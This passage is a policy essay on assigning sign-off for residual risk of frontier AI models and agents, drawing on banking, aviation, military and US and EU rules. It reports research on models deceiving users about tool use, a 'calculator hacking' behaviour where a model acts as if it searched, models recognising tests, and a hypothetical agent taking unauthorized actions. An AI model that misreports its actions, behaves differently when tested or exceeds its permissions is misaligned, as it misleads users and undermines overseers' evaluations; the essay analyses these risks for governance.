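- The organization that accepts the risk bears much of the loss.
- The organization can reverse the decision.
- Review keeps pace with change.

Neither field meets all five perfectly. Banks, for example, don't bear all their losses when the government insures their deposits. A frontier model doesn't have to meet them perfectly either, but where it falls well short, a signature alone gives little protection.

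### A boundary and a known use

A federal authorization covers a particular system, and a bank validates a model for a particular purpose. The Pentagon applies the same idea to weapons and equipment. According to a policy briefing published by NDIA, a defense industry association, a risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. If an official accepts the risk of driving a truck on paved roads, for example, that acceptance doesn't cover driving it on ice.

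A frontier model has no single purpose. The same model may summarize meetings, write code and answer medical questions, and its developer discovers some uses only after release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and software around it, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Companies also have no standard method for listing who depends on whom when one trains a model, a second adjusts it and a third connects it to email.

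The AI agent is easier to sign for because it has a fixed set of tools and permissions. The company could specify that the agent, running a particular model version, may send email and edit shared files but not make payments. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a similar hypothetical system with access to an email inbox. It recommends reassessing the decision if a more capable model replaces the current one or people start using the inbox for more confidential information. The change in how people use the inbox is easier to miss because the software stays the same.

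### Estimating the remaining risk

Older safety-critical industries set limits on the harm itself. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

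Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of these rules. A threshold is a level of skill that triggers extra safeguards. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack shows that harm is possible, but its likelihood also depends on how many people want to attack and how good the defenses are.

Test flights alone could not confirm the aviation limit, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts they understand. A language model has no such parts, so its developers depend more on testing the finished product.

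OpenAI has measured how well such tests predict behavior in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones.

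When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On banned content, where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's older tests, the method was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The predicted rates were generally within two to five times the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the method did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

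The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the test setup and the real product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

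The estimate of 200 unauthorized actions a day also comes from a test. If the real rate is five times higher, the agent will take 1,000 a day, and if the test underestimates the rate as badly as the calculator-hacking test did, it will take 4,200. The signatory could allow for a fivefold error by capping use at 50,000 sessions a day instead of 250,000, which would keep the agent within its tolerance of 50 unauthorized actions even if the real rate is five times higher.

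Older tests may predict badly partly because models can recognize them. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort sessions into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. Being given such a task could make a model suspect a test.

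A signatory can roughly estimate how often the agent makes everyday errors, but not how often it makes its rarest ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, but an agent with a million sessions a day would produce one every ten days on average. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million, the company would need about 30 million sessions without a failure, or a month of full use.

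### When the company can't pay for the harm

Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million but carries a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The company has only $2 billion, so that is the most it can lose.

| | The company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $50 million | $50 million |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $20 million | $100 million |
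| Expected result | $30 million gain | $50 million loss |
| Release is worthwhile if the chance is below | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If the chance of disaster is between 0.5% and 2.5%, the release is good for the company but bad for society as a whole, so a rational signatory who acts only for the company would accept the risk. Naming one executive, paying for better evidence and protecting dissenters wouldn't change this, because a careful and honest executive would get the same numbers. Some executives would refuse on moral grounds, against the company's financial interest.

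The example assumes that society gains only what the company earns. If users also gained more than $50 million beyond what they paid, the release would be worthwhile for society too. A company may sincerely believe that its model is this valuable, but it also has an interest in believing so.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay for all the damage they cause "judgment-proof". *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI legal services, cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell's argument that such parties disregard any liability beyond their assets. Lawfare applies this to frontier AI and notes that victims absorb the shortfall. For scale, it cites an estimate that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests testing whether a frontier company could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which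 insurers could feasibly cover, and the company in the example could not pay that much.

Ordinary insurance may not fill the gap. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies leave it unclear whether some losses are covered.

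Regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurs. In the example, a bond for the missing $8 billion would cost the company at least $80 million if investors priced the risk correctly. With its own expected loss of $20 million, the company would face the full $100 million and decide against the release. But the investors would have to estimate the 1% probability with no better record of past disasters than the company has.

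CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. This would help victims, but unless the government charged developers for the risk they create, the company would still lose at most $2 billion and would still release the model.

### Reversing a release

A company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours of a government directive. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to approve than a bridge. But if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy, and the company can't recall the model even if it later withdraws its approval.

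Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The company may be able to restore a deleted folder from a backup, but it can't take back a client list that the model has sent to a stranger.

Staged release limits the harm from a mistake. The company could let a few customers run 50,000 sessions and have staff review all of them. If the test was right, staff should find about ten unauthorized actions, and if the real rate is five times higher, about 50. The review would take almost 1,700 hours, but the company would learn of the error after about 50 unauthorized actions, rather than after a full release that produces 1,000 a day. Each stage needs its own signature, because otherwise the rollout will continue on schedule unless somebody objects.

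The reviewers also have to check more than whether the system meets the deployer's goals. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that measures such as retention and task completion show whether a system achieves those goals, but not whether it safely divides the work of repairing mistakes. For example, the agent could complete 99% of its tasks while its users spend hours restoring files.

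Staging protects much less against rare or deliberate harm. A failure that happens once in 10 million sessions has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 50,000 sessions, and a criminal who wants to misuse the agent may not be among the first customers.

### Review that keeps pace

Williams and colleagues studied four OpenAI models released between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two months. A bank that reviewed its models once a year, the minimum under the 2011 guidance, could have used and retired some of these between reviews.

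The risk can also change while a model is in use under the same name. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions and other settings during this period, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users. Either way, the rate a signatory approved in the first month may be quite different from the rate in the third.

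Certain events should prompt a new decision even if the current acceptance hasn't expired, as in the federal procedure. Under U.S. Air Force rules for one engineering test center, staff review high risks every year or whenever someone modifies the system, and a modification requires a new assessment and acceptance. For the agent, these events could include gaining a new tool or access to a new kind of data.

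If engineers update the agent every week, an executive who has to sign off each time will probably stop reading what they sign. The executive could instead approve a range for the predicted rate in advance, so that small updates need no signature. Engineers would repeat the deployment simulation after each update, and the acceptance would lapse if the predicted rate left the range or the agent gained a new power. Somebody would still have to check that the simulation matched real use.

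### Twenty acceptances of a 1% risk

Suppose twenty managers each accept an independent 1% risk of a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and nobody approved that combined risk. To keep the total at 1%, each could accept only about 0.05%.

The total also depends on how the risks are related. If one shared fault, such as a broken filter, would cause all twenty disasters, the chance of any disaster is still only 1%, but the company would have twenty at once.

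Whoever is responsible for total risk would need a list of every accepted risk and the authority to refuse another, even if it looks harmless by itself. The 2011 banking rules gave boards this responsibility for model risk, but it is mostly missing at frontier companies. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under their safety frameworks, developers tend to judge risks one at a time, often without a rule for judging them together.

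Risks are hard to add up when one is a financial loss from a cyberattack and another is discrimination. Some older industries allow a company to accept a higher risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere. Under such a rule, the agent's maker could accept more misdirected emails if the agent deleted fewer folders, but the people whose details the agent sent to strangers would gain nothing. Whoever owns the total risk should probably keep separate limits for harms to different people.

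An owner inside one company also cannot see risk building up across the industry. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, sometimes measured against a competitor's model. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last one on the market, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even if every company follows its rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem.

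### The risk owner in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal method to the UK nuclear industry in 1965 and argue that frontier AI developers use the term but follow little of the method.

In their account, regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk to tolerate. The risk owner, or duty holder, then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. Under British safety regulation, the test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop adding safeguards only when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just slightly higher.

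This test can correct some of the company's bias if the owner counts harm to everyone. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve the 1% chance of the $10 billion disaster. It would save society $50 million on average, but the company only $10 million. An owner who counts only the company's losses would reject it, while the British test would require it.

The agent is a closer case. Waiting two months for the fix would cost about $6 million and prevent about $600,000 of harm. The owner could argue that a cost ten times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, unless the $50 average leaves out a rare disaster.

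The test gives less guidance on extinction. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, and suggest that the British principle helps. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to avoiding it, so the owner would have to keep spending forever or never release the model. In practice, someone has to decide what chance of such a catastrophe is too high to accept, regardless of the cost of reducing it.

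Their stronger point is that a safety case should begin with development and continue until the company retires the system. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed its final tests. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to focus on deployment. The owner who signs at that point can't change the training data or earlier design choices, and may end up approving what the authors call "paper safety", an argument written to justify a decision already made.

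They are less convincing when they say the owner's decision is "implicit" in frontier companies' safety documents and model releases. A document can describe a remaining risk without anyone having accepted it. If a developer reduces the rate of deceptive behavior in tests from 10% to 1%, someone should still sign off on the remaining 1%.

Ziosi and colleagues also doubt whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The method works best on mature systems with well-understood hazards, and a polished argument about known risks may give the owner false confidence about unknown ones.

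### Raising the signatory's rank with the risk

The US military has a partial answer to who should sign off on which risks. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a safety standard for weapons and other systems, combines a hazard's severity and probability into a risk level. The department's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) assigns a signatory to each level. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists a September 2023 revision as the current version of the standard. That version still leaves the choice of signatories to the department's instructions.

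| Risk level | Who may accept it | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Program manager | No |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees several programs | Yes |
| High | The acquisition executive of a service such as the Army, or of the whole department | Yes |

The signatory must sign before the hazard puts people, equipment or the environment at risk. The users' representative must hold an equivalent rank, so a general can't get the required agreement from a junior officer. This gives users more power than OpenAI's safety advisers have.

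The standard would divide the work sensibly if applied to the agent. A misdirected email that costs $50 has "negligible" severity because the loss is below $100,000. Even if it happens constantly, the risk is only medium, so the product manager could accept it. Deleting a client's archive at a cost of $2 million has "critical" severity. If the company expects this to happen several times, the risk is high, and a top executive would decide whether to accept it. Senior people would review fewer files than an authorizing official who has to sign for everything.

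Grading each email separately leaves out the $3.65 million a year that the agent's mistakes cost. The top severity grade starts at a death or a loss of $10 million, so a $10 million accident gets the same grade as a $10 billion one. A frontier company would need severity grades above the current top one and a rule for adding up small harms.

The standard deals with uncertainty better than most frontier frameworks. It describes the failure rate of a software function as "difficult at best" to determine, so it bases the required analysis and testing on how severe the harm could be and how much the software controls without human intervention. If developers don't complete that work, they must record the risk at a level that depends on the same two factors. For the most dangerous software this level is high, and the program manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare the case for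 accepting a high risk.

One reviewer believes the agent goes wrong more often in longer sessions, but nobody has tested this. Under a rule like the military's, the missing test could send the decision to a more senior person. Without that rule, a product manager might take the lack of bad results as a good sign.

The requirement that users agree to the risk is harder to apply to frontier models. A military command can speak for the soldiers who will use a vehicle, but the agent has customers around the world, and the stranger's email exposes a client who may never have used the agent. A business customer could appoint a representative for its own staff, but for a catastrophe that could harm anyone, the representative would have to speak for the public.

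Rules about rank can also loosen in practice. At the Air Force test center, the local commander may accept high risks without consulting anyone outside the center, and higher-level safety offices need only be told within five working days after the decision.

### Limits that no one may waive

Raising the signatory's rank doesn't solve the problem of the $50 million release, because the chief executive, too, can lose no more than the company has. The company needs a limit that even the chief executive can't waive. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, and manufacturers can't choose a higher figure even when a new aircraft would be profitable.

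A company can remove a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. A limit that nobody inside the company can waive therefore has to come from a law, or from a contract that an outsider can enforce.

The limit should allow for error in the estimate. The European Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. In the example, society breaks even at a 0.5% chance of disaster. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of five, the company should stop at an estimated 0.1%.

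A company can meet a limit on an estimated probability simply by changing the estimate, as JPMorgan's investment office did in 2012. Rules that an inspector can check are harder to evade. For example, a company could be banned from running the agent with its activity log switched off, or from publishing the weights of a model that has reached a dangerous level of skill in outside tests.

Simple rules will sometimes block a safe release. If the real chance of the $10 billion disaster is 0.1%, the expected harm is $10 million, and blocking the release costs society $40 million on balance. Such rules therefore make the most sense for harms that a company can neither pay for nor undo. For misdirected emails, an executive should be able to grant a sixty-day exception, as long as they explain why.

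### What transfers, condition by condition

The older rules fit the agent's everyday errors much better than they fit a rare catastrophe caused by the model inside it.

| Condition | The agent's everyday errors | A rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and known use | Transfers, if the record lists the model version, tools, permissions and data | Does not transfer to a general-purpose model; a signature can cover only specified uses |
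| Estimable risk | Transfers with changes: a wide safety margin, then correction from real use | Does not transfer; missing evidence should raise the risk level and the signatory's rank |
| Bearing the loss | Transfers with changes: the company must compensate customers and other people it harms | Does not transfer beyond what the company can pay; needs an outside limit or compulsory cover |
| Reversibility | Transfers with changes: staged release, since the company can stop the agent but can't recall an email | Transfers in part for hosted models, which the company can withdraw; does not transfer for published weights |
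| Review that keeps pace | Transfers with changes: acceptance ends on a date or when the system changes significantly | Transfers with changes: review starts during development, and one person owns the total |

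## Organizations that deploy another company's model

Suppose a hospital buys the AI agent to handle its staff's email, calendars and shared files. The developer has already accepted the agent's 200 unauthorized actions a day, but for all its customers together, without knowing that one would give the agent access to patient records. The hospital still has to decide whether to accept the risk at its own site. It can't examine the model's training data, it has only the developer's word that the filter catches 90% of unauthorized actions, and the developer may replace the model next month.

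At the developer's rate of one unauthorized action in every 5,000 sessions, a hospital with 20,000 sessions a day should expect about four a day. The developer would hardly notice them. But if one in twenty is an email to somebody outside the hospital, such an email will go out about every five days, and some will contain patients' details.

### What each side can judge

The developer is best placed to judge the risks that are the same for every customer. A hospital, for example, has no laboratory for testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and no reason to set one up. But the developer doesn't know what the hospital will use the model for.

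| Question | Who can judge it | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help cause a catastrophe? | Developer | The hospital relies on the developer's tests |
| How often does the agent act without authorization in ordinary use? | Developer, from many customers' sessions | The hospital has too few sessions to check the rate quickly |
| Is the purpose suitable? | Deployer | Moving a staff meeting by mistake is a nuisance; moving a chemotherapy appointment is dangerous |
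| Who will use it? | Deployer | Night-shift nurses may not have time to read every draft |
| What can it reach? | Deployer | The agent can read patient records but not change them |
| What catches a mistake? | Both | The developer's filter, then the hospital's backups and a clerk who checks changes |

Permissions give the hospital the most control. If it blocks the agent from emailing outside addresses, the agent can't email patient details to a stranger, whether the filter catches 90% of unauthorized actions or 50%. The block also makes the agent less useful, and only the hospital can judge whether that matters. A bank might let the agent email customers but not handle payments.

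### Testing without access to the model

The hospital won't learn much about the overall rate from a short trial. If the supplier's figure is right, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of showing no unauthorized actions. If the real rate is five times higher, the chance is still 37%.

The hospital can learn more by testing situations that it knows are dangerous. For example, staff could set up 200 sessions involving two patients with the same name. If the agent confuses them 5% of the time, staff should see about ten mistakes. The developer may never have thought to run this test.

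US bank regulators take a similar view of models that banks buy. In their April 2026 guidance, the FDIC and the two other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data, validate it, and monitor its results. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, so a bank that bought the agent would be following these practices by choice.

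They would also be harder to follow. A bank can compare a credit model's predictions with the loans that later default, but the agent makes no such predictions, so staff would have to read the records of its sessions. The supplier of a frontier model is also unlikely to describe its training data in detail.

The 2011 guidance asked banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The new text leaves this out, which is unfortunate because a supplier may have to withdraw a model suddenly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A hospital that books appointments through an agent needs staff who can book them without it.

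A model can also change while the hospital is using it. GAO, Congress's auditor, lists declining performance over time among its concerns about AI that agencies buy. The hospital could negotiate for thirty days' notice of a new version, rerun its 200 sessions in that time, and let its acceptance lapse if nobody reruns them. Advance notice won't always be possible, since a supplier may need to fix a dangerous fault overnight, but the hospital should at least hear about the change the next morning.

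### How US agencies accept AI risk

US federal agencies are a useful test case for sign-off by deployers because they buy much of their AI and must publish lists of what they use. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed an origin, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. OMB's memorandum M-25-21 (2025), which is meant to speed up the government's adoption of AI, tells agencies to let trained officials accept AI risk at the "lowest appropriate level". It encourages agencies to choose officials who answer for the results of the work the AI supports. Such an official is closer to banking's model owner than to the authorizing official. The memorandum doesn't replace the security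 procedure, so a veterans' hospital that ran the agent would need an authorizing official to accept the risk of the computer system and could need another official to accept the risk of using the AI.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses qualify, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions about government benefits. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal where appropriate, and users and the public need a way to give feedback.

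The official who accepts the risk completes the impact assessment by signing it. The assessment describes the expected benefits, the possible harm to privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system. A reviewer from the agency who had no part in developing the system looks for gaps. The official must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, but doesn't have to follow them.

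Agencies have considerable freedom in choosing the reviewer. The Biden administration's 2024 rules assigned the review to the agency's Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, according to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026). Under the current rules, a junior colleague of the official who wants the system could do the review.

OMB also requires agencies that buy a model they can't inspect to test it in other ways, such as sending it queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. The hospital's test of patients with the same name would qualify. The vendor's own test is weaker evidence, since the vendor wants to keep the customer.

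Only the Chief AI Officer can waive a required practice, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. It makes sense to let lower officials accept ordinary risks and refer exceptions to a senior official, but the Chief AI Officer is an odd choice for that role because the same person must promote the use of AI in the agency.

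Langevin considers the grounds for a waiver looser than before, but FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* attributes the same wording to the 2024 policy. The new exemption for pilot programs of limited size and duration may be a more important loosening. These pilots need only the Chief AI Officer's certification and whatever safeguards are practicable.

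### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place for every high-impact use or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. There is no clean count of how many complied, but it gives results for fifteen of them, and two appear twice in this table:

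| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied, with no gap reported | Labor (one high-impact use) and Veterans Affairs (90 deployed uses) |
| Had gaps in their published records | NASA, State and the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy (two) and the Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Had a waiver | Energy (one) |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Small Business Administration |
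| Published a list without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Published no update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security |

NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. If an official had already accepted the risk, they did so without the comments OMB requires.

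The official inventories are more complete but older. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data, lists a completed independent review for only 37 of the 445 uses. Another 90 had a review in progress, and 318 had no answer. The missing answers overstate the problem, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires answers only for fully deployed uses. The data also appear to predate the April updates, in which Veterans Affairs alone filled in the safeguard fields for 90 uses. Still, only 29% of the uses with an answer had a completed review. Agencies reported on their own work, and a blank doesn't prove that nobody did the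 review.

Some agencies had started using systems before finishing the impact assessment. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 immigration officers were already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs, although their department had not completed its assessment. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses in the Justice Department's inventory had a completed assessment.

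Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's immigration enforcement agency moved a license-plate tool back to "pilot" status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. The agency also deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards, all of which had been marked "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, so the change could let the agency keep using the tool without finishing those safeguards.

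### Reclassifying instead of waiving

Agencies rarely used waivers. None of the compliance plans that FedScoop found in autumn 2025 reported an approved waiver. In April, the Energy Department waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool didn't need the review because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

One reason may be that reclassifying a system takes less effort than getting a waiver. A waiver needs the Chief AI Officer's personal approval and has to be renewed every year. If OMB presumes a use is high-impact, another official can decide that it isn't and send written notice to the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the decision but doesn't have to approve it.

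The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. MeriTalk reported that Homeland Security's first inventory listed 46 active uses of this kind and 51 that it accepted as high-impact. Brookings matched entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the riskier category. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

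Some of these decisions are reasonable. The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and an office assistant that drafts documents usually isn't used to decide anyone's rights. But a tool can strongly influence a decision without being its official basis. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool's summaries and recommendations will probably still strongly affect who gets the job.

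The personnel office's argument depends on officials having time for a real review. In October an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An official who must review 240 AI-assessed applications in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If the official simply adopts the results, the agency will have skipped the testing because it relied on a human review that barely took place.

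Agencies can also misclassify systems unintentionally. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in the spring. By September, its inspector general wanted it to classify its AI systems better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Europe leaves the judgment to the provider

Unlike the American memorandum, the European Union's AI Act has the provider judge the residual risk of "high-risk" AI systems. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

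Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. The Article doesn't specify who at the provider makes that judgment.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could present a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on people's rights before first use. Neither article requires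 anyone at the deploying organization to sign an acceptance of residual risk.

The European approach leaves the judgment to the company that knows the model, which makes sense for the filter's catch rate. It works less well for dangers the provider doesn't know about, such as a hospital's habit of storing two patients' files in one folder. The American approach has the opposite problem, because an agency official may sign off on a model that only the vendor understands.

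An agent that sorts email probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is. If the hospital used its email agent for this, it would count as the provider under Article 25 and would have to make the Article 9 judgment itself. The original supplier would normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the hospital would have the most responsibility for a risk it had the least information about, which is a good reason not to repurpose the agent.

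None of these duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Registers of agents and their owners

The hospital can't assign an owner to an agent it doesn't know it has. One department may buy an agent while another switches one on inside software it already uses. The hospital therefore needs a register of its agents, with the owners and expiry dates that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose.

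The federal inventory is a large public register, but it has no field for the person who accepted the risk or for an expiry date. OMB asks for the vendor's name, the system's purpose and a contact address. The signature of the person who accepted the risk should be in the impact assessment, but the inventory shows outsiders only whether an assessment exists. Agencies can also group common commercial uses, such as sorting email and scheduling meetings, so dozens of separate deployments could share one line.

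A hospital's own register could be more useful if it controlled the agent's access. The agent's login could expire on the same date as the risk acceptance. If the owner left the hospital, the personnel department would have to name a successor or switch the agent off. If the agent books urgent appointments, an automatic stop could disrupt them, so the owner would need a few weeks' warning.

### Who owns AI risk in companies

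Surveys suggest that many companies haven't reached this point. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) draws on the British standards body's 2025 survey of more than 850 business leaders in eight countries. The survey found that 24% had an AI governance program, 30% had a process for assessing AI risks and 47% controlled AI use through formal processes. Among chief executives, 31% said they were primarily responsible for AI strategy, investment and risk. BSI sells training and other services for AI governance, so it benefits from finding a gap.

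BSI also cites two surveys by other organizations:

- Foundry, a technology media company, surveyed 662 IT leaders and 249 business users. It found that 53% of organizations had a formal process for approving AI, while 83% had a steering committee or task force or planned to set one up.
- The AI Company Data Initiative covered 3,000 companies. It found that 40% had oversight of AI by the board or a committee, but only 12% had policies on human oversight of AI systems.

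These percentages come from different samples and questions, so they can't be combined into one estimate. They also don't measure who accepts residual risk. A chief executive may be responsible for AI strategy without knowing about the hospital's agent, and every member of a company's committee may expect someone else to sign. A better survey would ask each company who accepted the residual risk of its most recently deployed agent and whether that person could have refused.

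BSI, which helps companies set up arrangements such as a Chief AI Officer or ownership by business units, finds little evidence that any one of them consistently works better than the others.

### When a deployer's signature adds knowledge

A deployer's sign-off adds knowledge if it leads someone to find out something the developer didn't know. At the hospital, the signatory might ask for the test of patients with the same name, read the results and remove the agent's access to outside email. If the signatory only reads the supplier's brochure before signing, the hospital learns nothing new but can blame that person for a model they couldn't control.

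Some evidence suggests the federal trial has been useful. Around the April deadline, Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development, about 4% of the 94 it would otherwise have had in operation. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the standards. Staff may have noticed problems when they had to document safeguards, or they may have dropped systems that weren't worth the paperwork. Neither department has shown whether a signatory's judgment led to these decisions.

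The inventories could provide better evidence if agencies published what changed after the reviewer commented and before the official signed. An entry might show that the reviewer found too many mistakes in notes on patients with strong accents, and that the official then limited the tool to typed notes. If hundreds of entries showed no changes, the signatures would probably be a formality.

The contract also affects whether signing off shifts blame. If the supplier's terms made the hospital responsible for everything the agent does, the hospital would have to answer for the filter's catch rate, which it can neither measure well nor improve. It would be fairer for the supplier to commit to a maximum rate of unauthorized actions under stated conditions, and for the hospital to accept the risks that come from its own choice of purpose, users and permissions. The supplier would then be responsible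 if the filter let through five times as many unauthorized actions as promised, and the hospital would be responsible if a manager had restored outside email to save time.

A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get these terms or the staff to run 200 test sessions. It could share tests with other clinics, much as OMB tells federal agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. Each clinic would still have to check its own agent's permissions, because a test at a clinic where the agent can't change prescriptions doesn't show what the agent would do where it can.
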